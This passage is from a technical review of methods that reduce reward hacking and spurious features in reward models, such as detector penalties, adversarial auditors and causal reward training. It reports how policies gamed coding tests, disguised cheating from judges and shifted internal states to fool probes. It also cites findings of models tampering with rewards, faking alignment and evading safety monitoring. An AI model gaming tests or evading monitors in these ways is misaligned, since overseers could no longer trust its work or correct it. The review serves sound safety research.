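With neither shortcut covered, accuracy was 98.9% on images like the training set but 66.5% on the worst group. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, as the theory predicts. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered and 98.2% with both covered.

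So covering even half the list was worthwhile here. Covering the background lowered one group's score by 3.8 points and raised the worst group's by 27. The trained network could already recognise birds well, and once the background was covered, the watermark rarely outweighed the bird in its predictions.

Partial coverage worked much less well when the core was weak. In another experiment, a smaller network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in tiny images to which Alavi had added four shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time, and the network relied on them so heavily that its worst-group accuracy was zero. Covering all four raised this to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. When only some were covered, covering a shortcut that pointed to the right label while another still pointed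 to the wrong one lowered accuracy in the affected groups by an average of 32.7 points.

He then added four more shortcuts but still covered only the original four. In the groups where only the new shortcuts misled the model, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. Of the 15 groups, 11 became significantly worse and none improved. This is the most direct evidence that training a model to ignore several shortcuts does not teach it to ignore shortcuts in general.

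The eight-shortcut test also exposed a weakness in one auditing method, which randomises one feature at a time and counts how often the classifier changes its answer. Because the eight shortcuts mostly agree, the other seven usually keep the answer the same when one is randomised, and this method found nothing in three of five runs. Measuring how far the classifier's score moved, even when its answer stayed the same, found all eight.

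Covering a shortcut badly can also do harm. Some edits accidentally change the core feature, for example when an image editor replaces the bird but leaves the old label. When only the background was covered and 5% of the edits had this error, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The classifier learned to rely less on the bird and could still use the watermark. Alavi's theory predicts that a model can tolerate more bad edits as coverage grows. In the example with three shortcuts, the limit is a third of the edits when the weakest shortcut is uncovered and half when all three are covered.

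He also tried to automate the list. A program compared images that were difficult for the classifier with images it classified confidently, proposed differences in the setting as possible shortcuts, and tested each one by editing it. When the program could choose from a library of suitable edits, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a standard version of the bird task with only the background shortcut, rose from 74.1% to 93.5%. When another model generated the edits, accuracy reached only 80.0%. On photographs of faces, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, the generated edits didn't help. The program often identified the right shortcut, but the edits often failed to change it.

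### From classifiers to policies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In Alavi's one test on text, a classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. Training it on all 12 available kinds of rewrite raised its score on a set of trick questions from 59.0% to 64.7%, and no attempt to select the useful rewrites did better. The theory covers only linear classifiers, and the simulations agree closely with it but share its simplifying assumptions. The paper is a recent preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments.

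Two of those assumptions are doubtful for reward models. First, the theory assumes that a covered shortcut has no influence, which corrections to reward models rarely achieve. *ODIN*, for instance, nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length but left most of the preference for longer answers. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted errors appeared.

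Second, the theory assumes that features vary independently among examples with the same label, but features of writing overlap. Suppose flattery and confident wording nearly always appear together in the preferred answers. A reward model may divide the credit between them, and if a developer then removes flattery and retrains the model, it may give all the credit to confident wording. The worst case would hardly improve, and in this situation the reward model really would rely more on the remaining feature.

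Training a policy also differs from classifying images because a policy controls the features of its own answers. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for an artifact that is not on the list. By Alavi's condition the list is long enough, because a correct plain answer scores 1.0 and a wrong answer with the artifact scores only 0.4. But a correct answer with the artifact scores 1.4, so training will still favour adding it. At the optimum, the artifact's odds rise by a factor of about 2.2 when the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5, and by a factor of about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

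That would often be tolerable, since the answers remain correct. It is more serious if the policy can repeat the artifact. Unlike a watermark, which a photograph either has or lacks, flattering sentences can appear any number of times in an answer. If each one added 0.4 points, a wrong answer with three of them would score 1.2 and beat a correct plain answer. The classifier experiments don't search for such combinations, but reinforcement learning makes them more frequent whenever they score well. To find out whether the leftover artifacts are weak enough, a developer would have to measure their effect on answers the policy writes during training, which may contain them far more often than the original preference data does.

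## Penalising whatever a detector flags

A length penalty works because a program can count tokens. Nobody can write a similar formula for gaming a set of software tests, which a coding model can do in many ways. Developers can instead collect examples of such exploits (responses that score well without doing the task) and train a classifier to recognise them, or ask another language model to judge each response. If the detector returns a number $d(x,y)$ between 0 for a clean response and 1 for a certain exploit, the simplest way to use it is to subtract it from the reward:

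$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y).$$

Developers who use a detector don't have to define the artifact exactly. A detector that has learned from many ways of gaming tests may also recognise one its developers never saw, so it may leave fewer gaps than a list of named features. But this works only if new exploits resemble the known ones, and continue to do so while the policy trains against the detector, since any exploit the detector misses keeps its full reward.

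### Training a detector against an exploiting policy

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, rely less on known examples by having one model search for exploits while another learns to catch them. Both work against a reward model that stays fixed. The "Hacker" is a language model that learns, through PPO, to maximise

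$$r(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)$$

minus the usual KL penalty. Here $A$ is the probability, according to the "Auditor", that the response is genuine. The logarithm is 0 when $A = 1$ and −2.3 when $A = 0.1$, so the Hacker does best with responses that score highly and also look genuine.

The Auditor is a small network that takes as input the reward model's internal vector for each response. Its genuine examples are preferred answers from the preference data, which the researchers check against a separate measure of quality for each task. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. To filter those out, the method gives each answer a suspicion score, $(1-C)\,G$. $G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the amount by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. $C$ compares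 the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, inside the reward model, with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so $G = 2$. If $C = 0.9$, the Hacker's answer looks like a better version of the preferred one and its suspicion score is 0.2, but if $C = 0.1$, the score rises to 1.8.

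Training alternates between the two models. A store of past exploits that the Auditor missed keeps it from forgetting them as it learns to detect new ones. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a fresh policy on the reward $r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 for chat and 3 for code. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. At $\gamma = 2$, a response with the Auditor's average score for genuine answers keeps 79% of its reward, and one with its average score for exploits keeps 4%. Multiplying only makes sense for positive rewards, because it would raise the reward of an exploit with that average score from −1 to −0.04. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so a developer may have to shift them first.

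The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The retrained reward model learned from the Hacker's exploits but had no Auditor to help it.

| | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO, retrained reward model | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average tokens, length test | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Solutions that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
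| Problems solved, held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy and padding with almost no loss of helpfulness. It was less effective on code, where the policy still gamed tests nearly five times as often as before training.

The filter has a weakness that goes back to the preference data. If labellers favoured long answers, the direction from rejected to preferred answers includes length, and a padded answer looks less suspicious. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that exploits in the preferred direction may need other defences. The Auditor doesn't depend heavily on this part of the filter, however. Using $G$ alone reduced its average AUC from 0.82 to 0.78. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response, so 0.5 is chance.)

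### Whether a detector catches other exploits

Auditors trained only on sycophancy or only on length detected the other exploit with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, not far below the 0.82 and 0.79 they reached on the exploit they were trained on. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues also trained policies with each Auditor.

| Auditor's training examples | Sycophancy rate | Average tokens | Code gaming rate |
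|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Sycophancy and padding are both ways of pleasing someone who reads prose, and flattering answers may also be longer. A detector could therefore learn what the two have in common without learning anything about exploits in general. The code Auditor reduced sycophancy but could barely recognise sycophantic answers, so the reduction is weak evidence that it had learned something broader. An Auditor that suppresses rewards almost at random still weakens the pressure on the policy, which may explain much of the improvement. In the main experiments, a KL penalty alone cut Llama-2-7B's sycophancy from 71.8% to 57.6%.

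So the transfer probably wouldn't extend to an unrelated exploit. Training on all three kinds of exploit worked nearly as well as using a specialised Auditor for each, but it still requires a list of those kinds.

The habit of exploiting seems to spread more easily than the ability to detect it. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. A Hacker that trained only on sycophancy gamed tests 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%.

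### How policies get around detectors

In coding tasks, a program usually sets the reward by running tests, and a model can pass by interfering with the tests or by fitting its code to the visible cases. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole of this kind. They penalised whatever a detector flagged, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs. The detector was either a judge model that read the code or a probe, a small classifier that read the Qwen model's internal states.

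The detectors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they would work. The researchers also simulated detectors by flipping correct labels at random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real detectors that started out at least as accurate. A real detector makes the same mistakes on the same kinds of response, so a policy can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors. Policies trained against the judge increasingly wrote responses that made the cheating look legitimate. Those trained against the probe first exploited its existing mistakes, then changed their internal states in ways that lowered the probe's score.

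Adding a second judge may not help much. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%.

A detector also has to make cheating score lower than honest work. In this set-up, code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag subtracted 3. Wong and colleagues estimate that under a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, cheating earns $3.5 - 0.9\times 3 = 0.8$ points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 1.55, less 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. By the same arithmetic, the two score equally when the detector is 82.5% accurate. This break-even accuracy rises to 90% if honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, and falls to about 76% if they succeed 49% of the time. This may help explain why, without any detector, all runs on the hard problems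 learned to cheat but only 60% did on an easier set.

Raising the penalty suppressed more cheating, but when the penalty was proportional to the detector's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended up producing almost no correct code. Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, gives the policy less information about the detector. When the probe was the detector, dropping flagged responses prevented the change in internal states, but policies still exploited mistakes the probe had made from the start.

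### Detectors that held up

A detector penalty worked much better in *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prompted an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass coding tests by any means and collected its attempts. Their detector reads the internal states the model has already computed while writing its code, so it adds little computation.

They labelled every attempt to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. Where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating recognised attempts poorly, with AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65. Training on all attempts raised the AUCs to at least 0.96.

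The policy then trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus $\lambda$ times the detector's score. Results for one version of the detector were as follows:

| Penalty λ | Cheating, share of passing solutions | Honest passes, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An honest failure earns 0 and a cheating pass that the detector flags with certainty earns $1-\lambda$, so cheating can earn less than honest failure only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1. In the settings tested with $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, cheating fell to 1–5% of passing solutions. Some honest passes were incorrect, but the share of attempts that were honest and passed hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%.

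The choice of detector mattered. When Jiang and colleagues penalised cheating with a detector based on word frequencies, its AUC on the policy's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. The detector based on internal states, which had not been used in that run, still flagged 96% of the cheating.

The detectors' training examples are one likely reason the two coding studies got different results, though the studies also differ in other ways. The *HACKTRACE* detector was trained on examples of the same model cheating on the same kind of task, whereas the ordinary probe in the other study was trained on different datasets. A probe that Wong and colleagues trained on cheating from earlier runs in the same environment also suppressed cheating, but in runs with new random seeds the policy's internal states still shifted to lower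 the probe's score.

The same limitation appeared outside coding. In a biography-writing task where the policy learned to invent facts, the probe caught 68% of bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Using a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier problems almost eliminated the invented facts. A similar design eliminated the extra sycophancy that training had caused in a medical chat task, without reducing accuracy. These results support detector penalties when developers already have close examples of the exploit or a judge that is hard to fool. They come from small models with known loopholes, so they are weaker evidence about exploits that nobody has looked for.

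### What missed exploits can lead to

Exploits that get past a detector may affect more than the task where they occur. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Succeeding at milder forms of gaming made the models more likely to exploit later tasks, and some went on to tamper with their own reward without any training on that behaviour. Wang and colleagues also report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) linked reward hacking in Anthropic's production coding environments to wider misconduct, including sabotage-like actions and pretending to be aligned.

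In later work at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), researchers trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It stayed aligned in evaluations without a clear grader, so a developer who ran only those evaluations would have missed this behaviour.

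Models available in 2026 still game tests, though the published figures measure different things. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on coding problems that have no legitimate solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Rates on solvable problems could be very different. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, measured pass rates on coding benchmarks under a standard set-up and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter set-up. Newer models generally lost more than older ones, but OpenAI's GPT models had smaller gaps.

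METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

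Wong and colleagues note that earlier research found that penalising reasoning that a monitor flags can teach a model to hide its intent. METR therefore credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, and was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

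## Training the reward model on what makes an answer good

A detector still needs examples of the exploits it is meant to catch. Changing the reward model's training can avoid that need, but each such method relies on an assumption about how good features differ from bad ones.

### Showing answers with the wrong prompts

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal $S$, which is how much better one answer meets the prompt's needs than the other. The answers alone determine an artifact $A$, such as a difference in length, formatting or stock phrases. The labeller's choice depends on $S$ and possibly on $A$. Liu and colleagues want a reward model that is not influenced by $A$.

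An artifact that doesn't depend on the prompt stays in an answer when the answer is shown with a different prompt, but the answer's relevance disappears. Robust reward model training (RRM) uses this difference. For each preference pair, it takes two other pairs at random and shows all six answers with the original pair's prompt. It keeps the original label when both answers in a comparison were written for that prompt. If only one was, it labels that one the winner, and if neither was, it labels the comparison a tie.

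Suppose the first prompt asks why bread dough rises, and the borrowed pairs are about the capital of Australia and a bicycle puncture. In all three original pairs, the winner has headings and the loser doesn't. The six answers make 15 comparisons under the bread prompt:

| Comparison under the bread prompt | Number | Label | Effect of headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two bread answers | 1 | Original winner | Win |
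| Bread answer with headings, borrowed answer without | 2 | Bread answer | Win |
| Bread answer without headings, borrowed answer with | 2 | Bread answer | Lose |
| Bread answer and borrowed answer in the same format | 4 | Bread answer | None to see |
| Two borrowed answers in different formats | 4 | Tie | No difference |
| Two borrowed answers in the same format | 2 | Tie | None to see |

Trained on only the original pair, a reward model that detects only headings would increase their weight without limit. Suppose it can also detect whether an answer fits the prompt. It soon learns that fitting answers beat borrowed ones, so those eight comparisons stop affecting the weight on headings. The remaining one win and four ties give an average success rate of 60%. The best weight for headings is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so the artifact is much weaker but still present.

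Liu and colleagues take a random half of the extra comparisons and train only on those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability is wrong by at least 0.2. This favours cases where the model's biases cause errors. The added comparisons expanded their 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million examples.

According to their proof, the artifact no longer influences the label, but a flexible reward model could still reward headings only on answers that fit the prompt. This rule would agree with all 15 labels. Every tie is between two borrowed answers, so no tie trains the model to ignore headings when it compares relevant answers.

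The method reduced the bias towards length. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, with a 14-point gain on the "Chat Hard" subset and a four-point loss on reasoning. Choosing the best of 64 answers with the new reward model gave a length-adjusted win rate of 62.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.5% for the ordinary reward model. The chosen answers were also about 40% shorter.

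### Why sycophancy may escape

Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney", and the labellers prefer a reply that agrees. Under that prompt, the agreeing reply beats every borrowed answer. Under the bread prompt, it ties with other borrowed answers. Both agreement and quality depend on the prompt, and a correct and helpful reply would get the same labels, so the extra comparisons can't separate them. A stock phrase such as "Yes, you are right" is different because a reward model can detect it without using the prompt. Liu and colleagues planted a stock phrase in their experiments but didn't test sycophancy.

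The labelling rules also assume that the rejected answer is still acceptable for its own prompt. This assumption fails when the prompt asks for something dangerous and the rejected answer provides it, because the rules then label that answer as better than a harmless one to an unrelated prompt, such as one about bread. In the original experiment, accuracy on safety prompts rose by five points. But when Lu, Yang and colleagues retrained RRM on a different sample for *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0% with a large Gemma model and from 83.2% to 68.9% with a small one. They had to adapt the handling of ties to a Bradley-Terry reward model, which may also have contributed to the drop.

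### Editing answers to change their quality

Borrowed answers mostly teach the reward model about relevance, but a relevant answer can still be wrong. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to teach other aspects of quality directly. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model should score an improved version above the original and the original above a degraded version.

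Crome also shows pairs of answers, including the edited ones, with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For a tied pair with a score gap of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when $\Delta=0$. It is 0.69 there and 1.13 when the gap is 2.

The bread example shows what the two kinds of pair do. After one training step, the crude reward model at the start of this account gave a weight of 0.5 to a correct explanation and 0.5 to headings. Suppose Crome now makes the good answer's explanation wrong but keeps its headings. The original scores 0.5 higher than the rewrite, so its predicted chance of winning is 62%. One step of size 1 raises the weight on the explanation to 0.88 and leaves the weight on headings at 0.5. Next, Crome pairs the original answers, one with headings and one without, with the question about Australia.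 Neither explains anything relevant, so headings cause the whole 0.5 gap between their scores. One step on this tie lowers the weight on headings to 0.38.

Crome works only if the language model identifies the attributes that matter, its edits change them in the intended direction, and the true reward depends on nothing else. It therefore still relies on a list, but of attributes that make an answer good instead of artifacts.

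A list of virtues can be shorter than a list of artifacts if, as Srivastava and colleagues assume, quality has far fewer dimensions than the ways in which answers can differ superficially. In a simplified model with yes-or-no attributes and perfect edits, they prove that the part of the error caused by unlisted features grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so going from ten such features to a thousand would less than double it.

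In practice, an edit that makes an explanation clearer often makes it longer, so a pair meant to teach clarity may also teach the reward model to value length. Srivastava and colleagues expect the ties under unrelated questions to correct this, but a reward model could again learn to value length only in relevant answers. The list can also be wrong. If the language model listed a supportive tone as a virtue in itself, its edits would train the reward model to favour flattery.

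A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly reached 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning. On Chat Hard, Crome led by only about one point, and it trailed by three points with a Bradley-Terry version of the same model.

Some of the gain could come from knowledge passed on by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the edits. Crome still scored 85.2%, better than RRM, when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them, but that model was still three times the size of the reward model.

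Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on reWordBench, which changes the form of questions and answers in 23 ways, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of the 23, although its training included none of these changes. However, its accuracy on the altered text was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Most of Crome's advantage on the altered text therefore comes from its higher accuracy on ordinary text.

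### Compressing the reward model's representation

A reward model can also discard information without any new comparisons. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compresses the internal representation $h$ of an answer into a smaller set of values $z$ and computes the reward from those. It aims to maximise

$$I(z;\,\text{preference})-\lambda\,I(h;\,z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term favours information that predicts the labellers' choices, and the second charges for everything that $z$ retains. In practice, the reward model adds noise to $z$ and pays a KL penalty when its distribution moves away from a standard bell curve.

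This compression removes details that don't predict preferences, but artifacts are a problem because they do. Suppose exactly one answer in every pair has headings, and it wins 80% of the time. Knowing which answer has them provides 0.28 bits of information about the winner. Recording whether each answer has headings takes one bit per answer, which adds a penalty of 0.2 per pair when $\lambda=0.1$. This is less than 0.28, so in this idealised case the compressed representation keeps the headings.

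Compression can also discard important information. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to maths problems and made only the final answer wrong. They checked how often each reward model lowered its score, then trained policies with PPO. The table also includes GoalRM, which trains the representation to distinguish good solutions from bad ones as they develop.

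| Reward model | Score falls after the change | Policy accuracy, familiar benchmarks | Policy accuracy, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The starting policy scored 66.9% and 80.0%, so training with InfoRM made it much worse, even though InfoRM's accuracy on fixed pairs of solutions was within two points of the ordinary reward model's. Policies trained with InfoRM often stopped early or left out the marked final answer needed for grading. A reward model whose scores depend little on the final answer would do little to prevent this. Yang and colleagues reran this competing method themselves, though they used its recommended settings. InfoRM did not collapse in their dialogue experiments.

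### Splitting the representation in two

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, compresses the representation and also divides it into a "causal" part with 128 values and a "non-causal" part with 512. The reward depends only on the causal part. A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that the model can't throw information away, and KL penalties limit what each part holds. An adversary learns to predict the labellers' choices from the non-causal part, and training changes the representation so that the adversary fails.

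Length and flattery are meant to end up in the non-causal part, where they can't affect the reward. But if headings predict the labellers' choices, the adversary can use them. Training then favours removing headings from the non-causal part, and reconstruction favours putting them in the causal part. The objective sorts features by whether they predict preferences, so a feature can end up in the causal part even if it doesn't deserve a reward.

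Yang and colleagues prove that the right features can be recovered under two conditions. The data must come from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and the learned causal part must have the same distribution in all of them. They train on a preference dataset without environment labels, so nothing in the loss enforces the second condition.

CausalRM did better in experiments than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and before 30% of all answers in the test data. CausalRM chose the better answer in 70.6% of test pairs, compared with 59.2% for ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 67.3% without the adversary and to 46.0% without either KL penalty. The KL penalties, which limit information, therefore seem to contribute more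 to its accuracy than the adversary does.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) also splits the representation, but guides the split with a label for the unwanted feature, such as whether an answer contains a flattering phrase. Its method, CARD, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses text and then reconstructs it, and penalises any statistical dependence between the label and the part of the representation that will be kept. A reward model then learns from that part alone.

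CARD can provably isolate the features that don't depend on the label, provided the label influences all the others strongly enough. However, the tested version is a named-artifact control because it relies on that label.

The tests inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the training data and varied how often it accompanied the correct answer in the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for an earlier method that also penalises dependence on a named feature. All of these reward models used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and nobody optimised a policy against them.

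### Predicting the prompt from the answer

Lu and colleagues also use the relation between an answer and its prompt, but they measure it instead of creating mismatched pairs. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to predict a prompt's internal representation from the answer. If the answer addresses the prompt closely, the prediction error $s$ should be small.

The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them written by different language models. Lu and colleagues assume that all four answers share the prompt's intention, while artifacts vary independently of the prompt and cancel out on average. The assumption about artifacts is questionable because language models share habits. If they all use numbered lists for instructions, a numbered list helps the decoder predict that the prompt asked for instructions.

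With the decoder fixed, the reward model trains on

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+k\,(s_w-s_l)\big),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the errors for the winner and loser and $k$ sets the strength. The length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO has the same form, with token counts in place of prediction errors. If the winner reflects its prompt less well than the loser, the reward model learns less from that pair. The resulting reward is approximately the ordinary reward minus $ks$, so CARP is in effect a penalty for not reflecting the prompt.

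To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 preferred answers, making half of them longer and half more sycophantic. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the decoder adds information instead of copying the labellers, but it also means the decoder can't detect quality beyond relevance. They acknowledge that it may favour an answer that is on topic but false.

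An answer that repeats a user's mistaken opinion may also make the prompt easier to predict, so CARP could reward some forms of sycophancy. The rewriting test doesn't settle this, because adding flattery to an answer is different from endorsing a false claim.

With the larger Gemma model, CARP raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above the 85.9% that RRM reached on the same data. With the smaller model, RRM scored higher, at 75.5% against CARP's 74.5%. CARP did worse on safety than ordinary training with both models. A refusal reveals less about a dangerous request than an answer that complies, so the researchers switched the extra term off for the most extreme 7% of pairs.

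CARP improved the chosen answers only slightly. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, CARP's length-adjusted win rate was 49.9%, compared with 48.3% for ordinary training, and the unadjusted win rate didn't change.

### Comparison with named-artifact controls

Only Liu and colleagues trained policies to compare a method that needs no list of artifacts with one that controls for named artifacts. They used three reward models to label answers from the same Gemma model, trained a DPO policy on each set of labels, and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations.

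| Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | MT-Bench score | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| *ODIN* | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

*ODIN*, which controls only length, achieved almost four-fifths of RRM's gain in length-adjusted win rate and a slightly higher MT-Bench score. RRM's advantage is clearer in the unadjusted win rate, where *ODIN* fell below ordinary training. This suggests RRM kept some useful detail that *ODIN* removed, although judges' preference for long answers could explain part of the difference.

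Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with *ODIN* and with a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. They specified which artifact the two controls should remove. The table shows how often each reward model chose the better answer.

| Reward model | Maths, familiar data | Maths, other data | Planted phrase, familiar data | Planted phrase, other data |
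|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| *ODIN* | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

CausalRM's rewards also varied less with length. Their standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.12 for *ODIN* and 0.09 for the MMD penalty. This is surprising because CausalRM uses no label, while the other two methods are designed to remove the labelled artifact. The researchers didn't train policies against the two controls, so the result shows only that CausalRM works better on fixed test pairs.

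The most important comparison concerns artifacts that were not in the training data, because not needing a list is the main attraction of these methods. The studies provide little evidence on it:

| Method | Optimisation tested | Named-artifact control compared | Artifacts absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Best-of-N and DPO | *ODIN*, after DPO | Not tested |
| Crome | Best-of-N | None | 23 kinds of altered text |
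| CausalRM | PPO | *ODIN* and MMD, reward model only | Not tested |
| CARD | None | Dependence penalty, reward model only | Not tested |
| CARP | Best-of-N | None | Not tested |

The planted phrases don't count, since they appeared in the training data. Crome comes closest, but its test on altered text has no named-artifact control and doesn't involve an optimised policy. A stronger experiment would plant several artifacts, name only some of them for the control, then test policies trained with each method for the others. Alavi did something similar with image classifiers, but none of these five papers does it with reward models.

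### What the data can't reveal

Preferences alone can't separate a good feature from a bad one that accompanies it, so every method here relies on something besides preferences. One common approach is to look for features that keep predicting preferences when circumstances change. Suppose correct answers win 75% of comparisons in two datasets, while answers with headings win 80% in one and 55% in the other. The strong preference for headings then looks specific to the first dataset. But if flattering answers win 70% of comparisons in both, flattery looks as stable as correctness. A good feature can also look unstable, as when readers want brevity in a chat but not in a legal explanation.

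Ng and colleagues prove a version of this result for labellers who reward different features. Suppose one labeller rewards correctness, completeness and headings, while another rewards correctness, completeness and flattery. They share only the two good features. If labellers vary enough and their rewards are weighted sums of the features, a model can recover the shared features without a label for the artifacts. This works only if every labeller values every good feature and no artifact appeals to all of them. If both labellers also like long answers, the model can't distinguish length from a good feature. Ng and colleagues didn't test this version of CARD.

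Experiments that change one feature of an answer help only if someone knows how the change should affect the score. Yang and colleagues knew that changing a correct final answer in maths should lower the reward. Crome extends this approach to open-ended writing by having a language model judge what counts as an improvement. The reward model is then trained on any mistakes in that judgement, and a policy optimised against the reward model can exploit them.

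## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

A developer who doubts the reward model can limit how far the policy exploits it. Defences that do this need no list of artifacts, because they restrain the policy wherever the reward model is wrong. They reduce the damage from a flawed reward but don't correct it, so an artifact that raised the score before usually still does.

### A stronger KL penalty

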